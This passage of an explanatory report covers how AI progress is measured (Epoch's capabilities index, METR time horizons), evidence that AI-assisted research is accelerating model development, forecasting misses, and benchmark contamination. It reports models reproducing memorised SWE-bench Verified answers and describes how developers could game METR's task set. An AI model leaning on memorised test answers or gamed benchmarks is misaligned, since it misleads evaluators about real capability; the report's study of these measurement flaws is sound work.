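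The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when it gets new results, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again.

### How precise is the index?

Epoch AI publishes a 90% credible interval for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, whose values it fixes. If the statistical assumptions hold, each interval has a 90% chance of containing the model's true ability relative to those two models.

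In the 2025 study, predictions typically missed the real score by about 10 percentage points. In the middle of the curve, an error of that size corresponds to about 2 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 5 on WeirdML. By a rough calculation that assumes independent errors, a model with only four such scores has a 90% interval of about ±1.6 points if all four tests are as steep as ARC-AGI, and ±4 if all are as shallow as WeirdML. Uncertainty about the benchmarks' difficulties widens the interval further. A lead of one or two points between such models is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

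The estimates are least certain for the newest and hardest benchmarks. When almost every model scores near zero, the data can show that a test is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these tests.

A more basic objection is that one number can't describe a model that is good at some things and bad at others. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The index averages over such differences. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* therefore gives separate scores for areas such as mathematics and software engineering. A model might score 160 in mathematics, for example, but only 155 overall.

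The problem is worse when the comparison includes people. Most people get nearly everything right on ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on specialist science questions like those in GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that no single scale can produce both orders of difficulty, and uses four separate abilities instead. Among models alone, one number works fairly well, and it explained an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

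The choice of benchmarks also matters. The 2025 collection leaned towards mathematics and reasoning, and the method counts each benchmark once, however many questions it has, so splitting one into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. Developers may also train their models with well-known tests in mind. To check for this, Ho and colleagues estimated abilities separately from benchmarks that leading developers report and from benchmarks they don't. The reported benchmarks gave estimates 0.12 units higher on average, about a ninth of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Chance could explain the difference, so this is at most weak evidence of a small bias.

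### Measuring difficulty in human time

METR's unit, the time horizon, is much easier to picture than an ECI score. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the estimation method.

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete tasks as quickly as they can. They average about five years of relevant experience. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

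The model then attempts each task, normally six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the model's 50% horizon, the curve is

chance of success = 1/(1 + e^(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

This has the same form as the ECI formula, with log₂ *h* as the ability and log₂ *t* as the difficulty. The number *b* determines how much the chance of success falls each time the task's length doubles.

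For example, if *h* is 4 hours and *b* is 0.6, the model has a 77% chance of success on a one-hour task, 50% on a four-hour task and 23% on a 16-hour task. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the exponent equals −ln 4, or about −1.39. That length is 4 hours halved about 2.3 times, or roughly 48 minutes.

A four-hour horizon refers to the time the tasks take people, and models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

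The logistic curve is a convenient fit and does not explain why models fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and compared the logistic curve with one on which success decays exponentially with the time a human needs, which assumes that every extra minute carries the same risk of failure. The two curves ranked models in much the same order and gave broadly similar 50% horizons.

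The choice of curve matters at high reliability, though. For a model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours, the 99% horizon is about three and a half minutes on the exponential curve and a little over one minute on the logistic curve in the example. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because they would be so sensitive to the method and partly because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. This leaves a gap for anyone who wants to know when a model can work without supervision.

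### When the tasks change

METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, using 170 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, added 73 tasks and removed 15, for a total of 228. It also updated 53 existing tasks, some because of confusing instructions or scoring errors. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The table shows how some models' 50% horizons changed, with 95% intervals in brackets.

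| Model | First version (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

GPT-5's horizon was 26 times that of the first GPT-4 in the old version and 61 times in the new one, although the models were the same. METR attributes the changes mainly to the different tasks and to chance, and only a small part to new testing software. The trend therefore depends on which tasks METR happens to include, though most of the new estimates lie within the old intervals and so don't show that the first version was wrong.

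The extra long tasks narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31, and the lengths of the others were estimates. Newer models soon solved most of them. METR needs tasks that a model usually fails as well as tasks it usually solves to find where its success rate falls to 50%. With few failures, a handful of tasks determines where the curve crosses 50%, and a much longer horizon would fit the data almost as well.

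The time horizon has no maximum value, but the task set behind it can saturate like any other benchmark. This happened with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The model had solved 14 of 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the model's time horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally. In May, METR added a notice to its results that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

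In METR's next update, in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. The update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It also included more open-ended tasks, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the models' evaluations useful. A program can't score such a task, so the result depends on the judges as well as the model.

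Cotra questions whether the time horizon still makes sense for projects that would take one person a month, and more testing won't solve this problem. Fixing one bug is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long project often consists of smaller jobs. If a group of AI agents can divide up the work and keep good records, a model that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might manage much larger projects. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need. METR already excludes the simplest version of the problem by counting a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks, not as a 1,000-hour task.

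### Is every tenfold step equally hard?

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that a task's difficulty for a model rises by the same amount with each doubling of the time humans need to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption using results for 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. They let the relationship between human time and difficulty bend to fit the data.

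The curve relating task difficulty to task length was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If all tasks between 2 and 30 minutes were equally hard, a tiny improvement could move a model's horizon from one end of that range to the other.

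To check that the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups, keeping related tasks together. They fitted their curves to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth. Their predictions were more accurate than a straight-line method's on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the new estimates for some of these models fell outside METR's published intervals. The estimates for the strongest models hardly changed, so the criticism affects horizons from the GPT-4 era more than recent ones.

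Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability without converting it into minutes. After they rescaled these estimates to match METR's units, the results were almost identical to METR's horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons were. METR's chart may therefore track ability well even where its minutes are wrong.

Repeated attempts at the same task add less information than independent attempts would. In 83% of cases, a model either succeeded on every attempt at a task or failed on every attempt, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Adding more kinds of task would improve precision more than rerunning existing ones.

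The time a task takes people isn't always a good measure of its difficulty for a model. METR found only a weak relationship between the two in its tests on video understanding. Even for software, Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight line should continue beyond the longest tasks they studied, which take people up to about 30 hours. Difficulty might level off again or rise more steeply. This warning applies to the longer tasks of November 2026, and checking whether the line continues for those tasks requires results from models that fail on many of them.

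### Errors in the human times

METR's calculation treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although some of these times come from only a few people and others are guesses. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included, and their uncertainty intervals widened by 14%.

A consistent error would distort the horizons more. If the recorded times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between two people, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A published horizon of 10 hours could really be about 4 hours or 23 hours.

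One likely source of such an error is that METR averages only successful attempts. People who give up after a long time would have needed even longer to finish, so leaving them out makes a task look shorter than it is. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But METR thinks its times are probably too long, because the people it hires are new to each task, whereas professionals doing similar work in their own jobs know the background. Part of the disagreement is about which people a model should be compared with.

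The horizon's doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all tasks equally doesn't change the doubling time, because if every human time should be 2.3 times as long, every horizon should be 2.3 times as long too.

An error in the human times that grows with task length would change the doubling time. For example, long tasks would look too short if METR had used more skilled people for the harder ones, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test. If every recorded doubling in task length were really 1.2 doublings, the horizon would double in about 17% less time than METR reports. The stable doubling time is therefore reassuring about random errors in the human times, but it doesn't rule out an error that grows with task length.

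### What "linear" and "exponential" mean here

Ho and colleagues compared their ability scale with METR's first set of horizons and found a close relationship. Each extra unit of ability multiplied the horizon by about 40. Their formula gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 4 minutes and GPT-5 one of about 3 hours, close to METR's own figures. The table applies the formula to the four abilities in the earlier example. The last two horizons in the table are extrapolations beyond the models in the study.

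| Ability | Score on the example benchmark | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25 seconds |
| 2 | 82% | 16 minutes |
| 3 | 95% | 11 hours |
| 4 | 99% | 440 hours |

If a model's ability rises by one unit a year, its progress is linear on the ability scale, exponential in time horizon, measured in hours, and slowing in benchmark score, measured in percentage points. A claim that AI progress is exponential is therefore incomplete without the quantity that is growing. A straight line on the ECI is not evidence against exponential growth in time horizons.

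The ability scale also depends on a choice of formula. Epoch AI intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on its index, but which gains count as equal depends on how the formula relates ability to benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues also tried a formula in which scores rise in a straight line with ability until they reach 100%, and it fitted the data about as well as the logistic one. Under the straight-line formula, going from 85% to 95% on a benchmark takes the same gain in ability as going from 50% to 60%, while under the logistic one it takes about three times as much.

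The scale itself can make progress appear to speed up. A model series that improved at a steady rate would cross the flat region between 2 and 30 minutes quickly, so its time horizon would seem to jump. A speed-up is more convincing if it also appears on a scale that doesn't use human times, such as the ECI. The two methods can still share weaknesses, though, because both rely heavily on tasks with easily checked answers.

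None of these choices affects the date when a model first completes a particular task or the share of attempts that succeed under stated conditions. A capability threshold based on such a result means the same thing after Epoch AI recalculates its index or METR replaces its tasks, but a threshold of 160 ECI points or a 40-hour horizon would have to be tied to a fixed version of the scale.

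## Is progress speeding up, and did forecasters expect it?

The best AI models have improved about twice as fast since 2024 as they did before, measured by either the ECI or time horizon. Whether the pace is still rising is much less certain. If it rose once, from 6 ECI points a year to 14, and stays there, planners can forecast by extending a straight line from today, but that forecast will soon be too low if the pace keeps rising.

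### The measured rates

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, and since then the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. The best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI split the scores by date instead of model type and found that the pace rose by 90% in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15.

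Using its original tasks, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons doubled around every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In a November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

| Measure | Slower pace | Faster pace | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, older kind of model and reasoning models | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 2.3 |
| ECI, before and after April 2024 | about 8 points a year | about 15 points a year | 1.9 |
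| Time horizon | doubles every 7 months (3.3-fold a year) | doubles every 3.6 months (10-fold a year) | 1.9 |

The public ECI and METR's time horizon show surprisingly similar rates of progress. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 24 points apart on the public ECI, or 1.05 units on the original scale. Each original unit multiplies the time horizon by about 40, so a gain of 14 public points a year should multiply it about tenfold. A doubling time of 3.6 months gives the same yearly increase. The check is only partly independent, because Ho and colleagues derived the factor of 40 from METR's data.

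Some of the change in doubling time comes from METR's choice of tasks. Switching to the January 2026 task set was enough to shorten the measured doubling time between the first GPT-4 and GPT-5 by a fifth, from about six months to a little under five.

The ECI has a different weakness, because its faster period follows a pause. In the scores behind Epoch AI's earlier analysis, the best score rose about 7 points between GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and GPT-4 a year later, then less than one point in the eleven months to Claude 3 Opus. Including those flat months in the earlier average makes the later pace look faster by comparison. Without them, the earlier pace is still about 7 points a year, against 14 or 15 later, so the pause can't explain the whole speedup. But the 90% interval for GPT-3.5's score runs from 104 to 122, so any estimate of the early pace is uncertain.

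The date of the change is uncertain too. April 2024 is five months before the first reasoning models came out, so those models can't have caused a break that early. Progress among non-reasoning models also seems to have sped up. They gained 11 points from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-4.5 a year later, almost twice the average rate Epoch AI gives for them. Either the speed-up had several causes or its date is off by a few months, and there are too few record-setting models to tell which.

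After September 2024, the best ECI score rose at a nearly constant rate of about 15 points a year. It gained 13.4 points in the eleven months from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 12.5 in the ten months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. The ECI shows only one change of pace up to June 2026.

### A test against constant growth

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) judged each curve by how well it predicted later results, because anyone can find a place to put a bend in a finished chart. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from the second version of WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

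The comparison covered eight curves. One was a single straight line, which means constant progress. Another used separate lines for reasoning models and all others. In a third, the data determined whether the line bent and where. The other five steepened over time, and the last of these was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

For the ECI, the researchers first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured its prediction error over the next six months. They then added one model at a time, repeating the process until they reached the end of the data. They also dropped results, one at a time or in blocks, to see whether this changed which curve performed best.

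Another check accounted for how often developers release models. More frequent releases produce more record scores, which can look like faster progress on a chart. Filling in daily values between records removes this effect, and the main conclusions stayed the same.

On three of the four measures, constant growth gave less accurate predictions than curves that speed up. The pair of straight lines gave the most accurate predictions. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

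WeirdML was the exception, with a single straight line predicting its results best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained models for these conditions. The data may also be too thin to show a break, since they include only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

Three of the four measures sped up, but all three draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Developers train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets a reward for each success. The three results are therefore closer to one finding than to three separate confirmations.

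METR's November tests included some tasks without a checkable answer. According to Newsroom America, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but they could still be improving quickly at it. To find out whether progress in judgement has sped up as much as progress in programming, researchers would need several years of scores on the same open-ended tasks.

The study is good evidence against constant growth in these fields but poor evidence about the future. Several of the upward curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a growth rate, and those curves give very different forecasts for 2027. The two lines also depend on hindsight, since nobody in June 2024 could have drawn a separate line for models that didn't exist yet.

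### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The main evidence for a second rise in pace comes from inside one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. A passage from METR that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* adds benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.)

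METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate is based partly on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

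The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. When METR analysed the same scores in other reasonable ways, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any speed-up. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

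METR guesses that AI-assisted research accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%. If so, and if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before even without the extra help from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation isn't the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the first part of the speed-up in late 2025. It also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

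Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to say that it had relied on redacted evidence, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the matter.

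Several other details affect how far to trust the result. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic before or during the work and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their contribution. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies later if it criticised redactions.

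METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### How much faster would the researchers have to work?

If AI doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than twofold. Cotra (2026) estimated the size of that speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

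In this model, a system's capability depends on the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Suppose a share *s* of the earlier progress came from better methods. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate and overall progress doubles, methods must improve 1 + 1/*s* times as fast as before. If *s* is between a half and two thirds, they must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

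Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and AI assistance doesn't supply more of it. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so progress in methods grows with the square root of labour. Labour therefore has to become 4 to 9 times as productive for methods to progress 2 to 3 times as fast. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates that labour has to become ten times as productive as it is today. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

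The answer depends heavily on the weight given to labour. If methods have to progress 2.5 times as fast, the required gain in labour is about 6 times with equal weights, about 21 times with a 30% weight on labour, and less than 4 times with a 70% weight. Informal reports by staff are also weak evidence, because people may count the tasks that AI speeds up and forget those it doesn't. A reader who finds a tenfold gain implausible can take the same calculation as a reason to doubt that AI caused most of the speed-up.

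### A jump, a late arrival or a rising pace

Mythos, a family of Anthropic models larger than the company's earlier Opus line, scored well above previous models, and some readers of METR's chart see a single step there with an unchanged pace otherwise. Mowshowitz accepts that one could argue this from public models alone, but thinks the scores of unreleased models rule it out. Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

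dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump combined with a smaller change of pace fits well. On this reading, progress after Mythos is 1.63 times as fast as before it. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, and dprkay takes them to be versions of the same models. They would then add less independent evidence than the number of dots on the chart suggests.

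*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), another LessWrong thread, updated after METR's assessment, raises a more serious challenge. It argues that each developer's progress speeds up only once, by a factor of about two, when the developer starts large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. On this account, OpenAI pulled ahead when it got its speed-up in 2024, and Anthropic caught up after getting the same one in late 2025. The best models overall are not improving four times as fast as before 2024, as they should be if AI-assisted research had doubled the pace again.

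Whether public ECI scores show that only Anthropic sped up depends on the end date. OpenAI's best score rose by about 15 points a year between April 2024 and October 2025, and by about 14 a year from then until the end of July 2026. Anthropic's rose by about 13 a year up to September 2025 and about 19 a year afterwards. If the data stop at the end of May instead, OpenAI's later rate is 18 and Anthropic's is 16, so both companies sped up by about 3 points a year. The difference comes from a single release in June, Claude Fable 5, and two months without a new OpenAI record.

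Nostalgebraist's account explains why the overall record stayed on a straight line. METR's public evidence doesn't explain this, but METR's account is also supported by evidence that outsiders can't read. It should soon be possible to test the two accounts. If Anthropic only arrived late, its pace should level off near the new rate. If AI-assisted research is the cause, its pace should keep rising as the models improve, and other developers with similar models should speed up too.

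Limits on computing power could slow all developers in the meantime. Suppose reinforcement learning used 1% of a developer's training computation at first and now uses half. Its share has grown fiftyfold but can now at most double. After that, the computation used for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total, which depends on chips, electricity and money. By this argument, the fast pace since 2024 is temporary. The ECI showed no slowdown up to June 2026, so either developers hadn't reached the limit or something else, perhaps AI-assisted research, had made up for it.

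### What forecasters expected

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher who had helped to create MMLU and MATH, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI models would reach by June 2022. The forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU, but the actual scores were 50.3% and 67.5%. The forecasters had not expected a score above 50% on MATH until 2025.

Unlucky timing made the MATH forecast look worse. Google announced Minerva, the model with the record score, in the last days of the forecast period. If the announcement had come slightly later, the forecast would have looked much better, though it would still have been badly wrong about the following year. Steinhardt's other two questions were about recognising actions in video and recognising pictures altered to fool models. The video score, on the Something-Something benchmark, came within about two points of the forecast,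 while models did worse than forecast on the altered pictures.

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast what METR's time horizon would be at the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because the pace might have picked up recently, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. Seven weeks later, after Claude Opus 4.6 had solved most of METR's longest software tasks, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

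Most of the original error came from the assumed doubling time. Starting from five hours in November 2025, a doubling time of seven months gives about 18 hours at the end of 2026, while 3.6 months gives a little over 60. Cotra saw that the trend might have changed but moved the forecast only a small part of the way towards the faster trend. The revised guess of 100 hours may be too high, because it requires a doubling about every three months, which is faster than METR's latest estimate.

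People closer to the evidence were also surprised. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, reviewed 18 months of forecasts in October 2026 and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Professional forecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath was more optimistic than most, at 32% by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September.

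| Forecast | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Time horizon, end of 2026 (Cotra) | 24 hours | over 100 hours (Cotra's revised guess) |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September |

The FrontierMath result needs to be adjusted because Epoch AI repaired the test. A model that solved 94% of the sound problems would have scored about 55% on the old version if it got no credit on the 42% of problems with fatal errors. Todd's forecast would still have been far too low, but by 23 points instead of 62.

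### Errors in one direction

Most of these forecasts were far too low, but that is weaker evidence of a general bias than it seems. People are more likely to write about a forecast that failed dramatically than one that was right. The misses also cluster in mathematics and programming, where progress sped up and anyone extending the older trend would have guessed too low. The later misses may therefore all come from one mistake, underestimating reasoning models. Forecasters can also expect too much progress, as they did for altered pictures in Steinhardt's results.

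Still, a planner should correct for it where the record is clear. Suppose a government official in November 2025 wanted new rules in place before models reached a time horizon of 40 hours, three doublings from five hours. If each doubling took seven months, as in the older trend, the official would have until August 2027. If each took 3.6 months, the deadline would be October 2026. If the faster pace held, rules timed to the older trend would be ten months late, and the delay would grow with every further doubling.

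The official could have avoided most of that delay, even without predicting the pace correctly, by planning for the fast end of the range. Cotra's forecast gave a 20% chance of passing 40 hours by the end of 2026. If a rule takes a year to write, a 20% chance of being too late may be reason enough to start at once. If progress turns out slower, the drawback is that the rule is ready before anyone needs it.

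## Do rising scores mean that models do real work better?

A government that uses benchmark scores to decide when to introduce rules assumes that models improve at real work about as fast as they improve on tests. This assumption can be wrong for three reasons. The training data may have included the test answers, which is called contamination. Developers may have trained the models on tasks like those in the test. Or the test may cover only work that is easy to grade.

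### Answers in the training data

The best-documented case of contamination is SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software faults that OpenAI published in August 2024. The faults come from 12 public Python projects, and people had already repaired them. A model gets a description of each fault and the code as it stood before the repair. It succeeds if its own repair passes tests it hasn't seen.

The benchmark also mattered for safety. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a model's ability to complete software tasks on its own as a key part of the "medium" risk level for autonomy in the company's safety framework.

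By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, and OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many of the tests are faulty. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in about 82 (59.4%). In one, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. If nobody could solve those 82 problems without inside knowledge, and all the others were sound, a model without that knowledge could score at most about 83.6%, less than three points above the best score.

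The other reason is contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them depends on a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description doesn't explicitly ask for, but the model's written reasoning identified from memory roughly which version of the software had introduced it. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had risen over the previous six months. But earlier record-holders may have solved some of them too, so contamination doesn't necessarily explain the rise.

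OpenAI then had GPT-5 question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem for up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced the official repair or the exact wording of the description for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's identification number to do this. GPT-5 had the official answers and could have given them away, but another model checked the strongest cases for such leaks. The experiment is good evidence that the models had seen some of the problems before, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores.

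Contamination overstates a model's ability, while faulty tests understate it. Faulty tests may matter more when assessing risk, because they can hide a dangerous ability. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the same questioning produced fewer and milder signs of contamination on that benchmark. But a later OpenAI audit estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too.

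### Practising for the test

A model's score on questions it has never seen can also overstate its ability if it has practised on similar ones. Fu and colleagues measured this effect in their clock experiment, where extra training improved GPT-4.1 mostly on familiar styles of clock. A test that used only those styles would have shown a large gain in reading clocks.

Small tests are the easiest to practise for. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a developer could lengthen a model's time horizon by training it on cybersecurity contests. METR's early task set had only six tasks that take people between two and four hours, and most of them came from such contests. Passing one more of these tasks raised the success rate in that range by about 17 percentage points, and descriptions of the tasks were public. The paper's argument is about what a developer could do, and METR has since enlarged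 the set. Ho and colleagues found at most weak evidence that training for well-known benchmarks inflates scores.

Practice can also produce real ability. A model trained on cybersecurity contests probably gets better at breaking into computers, and that deserves an assessor's attention. But this doesn't show that the model has also become better at other work, such as managing a research project.

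### Work that is hard to mark

The newsletter Understanding AI points out that METR's tasks, like those in most benchmarks, are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, while a lot of human work isn't. Developers also favour this kind of task when they train models.

METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested before had failed. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, although the software tasks alone were too easy to set any upper limit on its ability.

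The November update by Kinniment and colleagues tested judgement more directly, with tasks that have no answer key. The models did not design any evaluations that METR's staff found useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America, which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

But the models had improved. METR now rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar is presumably lower than real usefulness, or the two verdicts would conflict. A shift between two verbal grades can't be turned into a doubling time, and Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. So the evidence suggests that models' judgement lags behind their programming, but it doesn't show whether the gap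 is narrowing or widening.

Even among tasks that are easy to mark, time horizons vary greatly with the kind of work. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reported that time horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models perceive images poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. METR also mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two. This is sensible, because a benchmark is useless if scores don't change, but it probably makes progress look faster than it is on work chosen without regard to what models are about to learn.

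### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how well the company's coding agents do on tasks from its own researchers. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents finished 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

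The kind of task mattered more than its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs a finished model for users. The gap was 54 percentage points, compared with 11 between the two task lengths.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such figures with METR's chart. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, estimated the length of task at which each company's models succeed 80% of the time in internal use. For the same models, extrapolations from METR's data gave lengths 33 times his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times his estimate for Google. Naam also gives larger ratios, of 133 and 177, but these are less fair because they compare the companies' internal figures with an estimate for the best model from any company.

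The larger ratios and the 26.7-hour estimate for the best model imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If Naam used the same 12 minutes in the fairer comparison, the METR-based horizon for OpenAI's model was about 6.6 hours.

OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check. The table uses METR's logistic curve, fitted through the two published lengths, with two-to-four-hour tasks set at 2.8 hours and four-to-eight-hour tasks at 5.7 hours.

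| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
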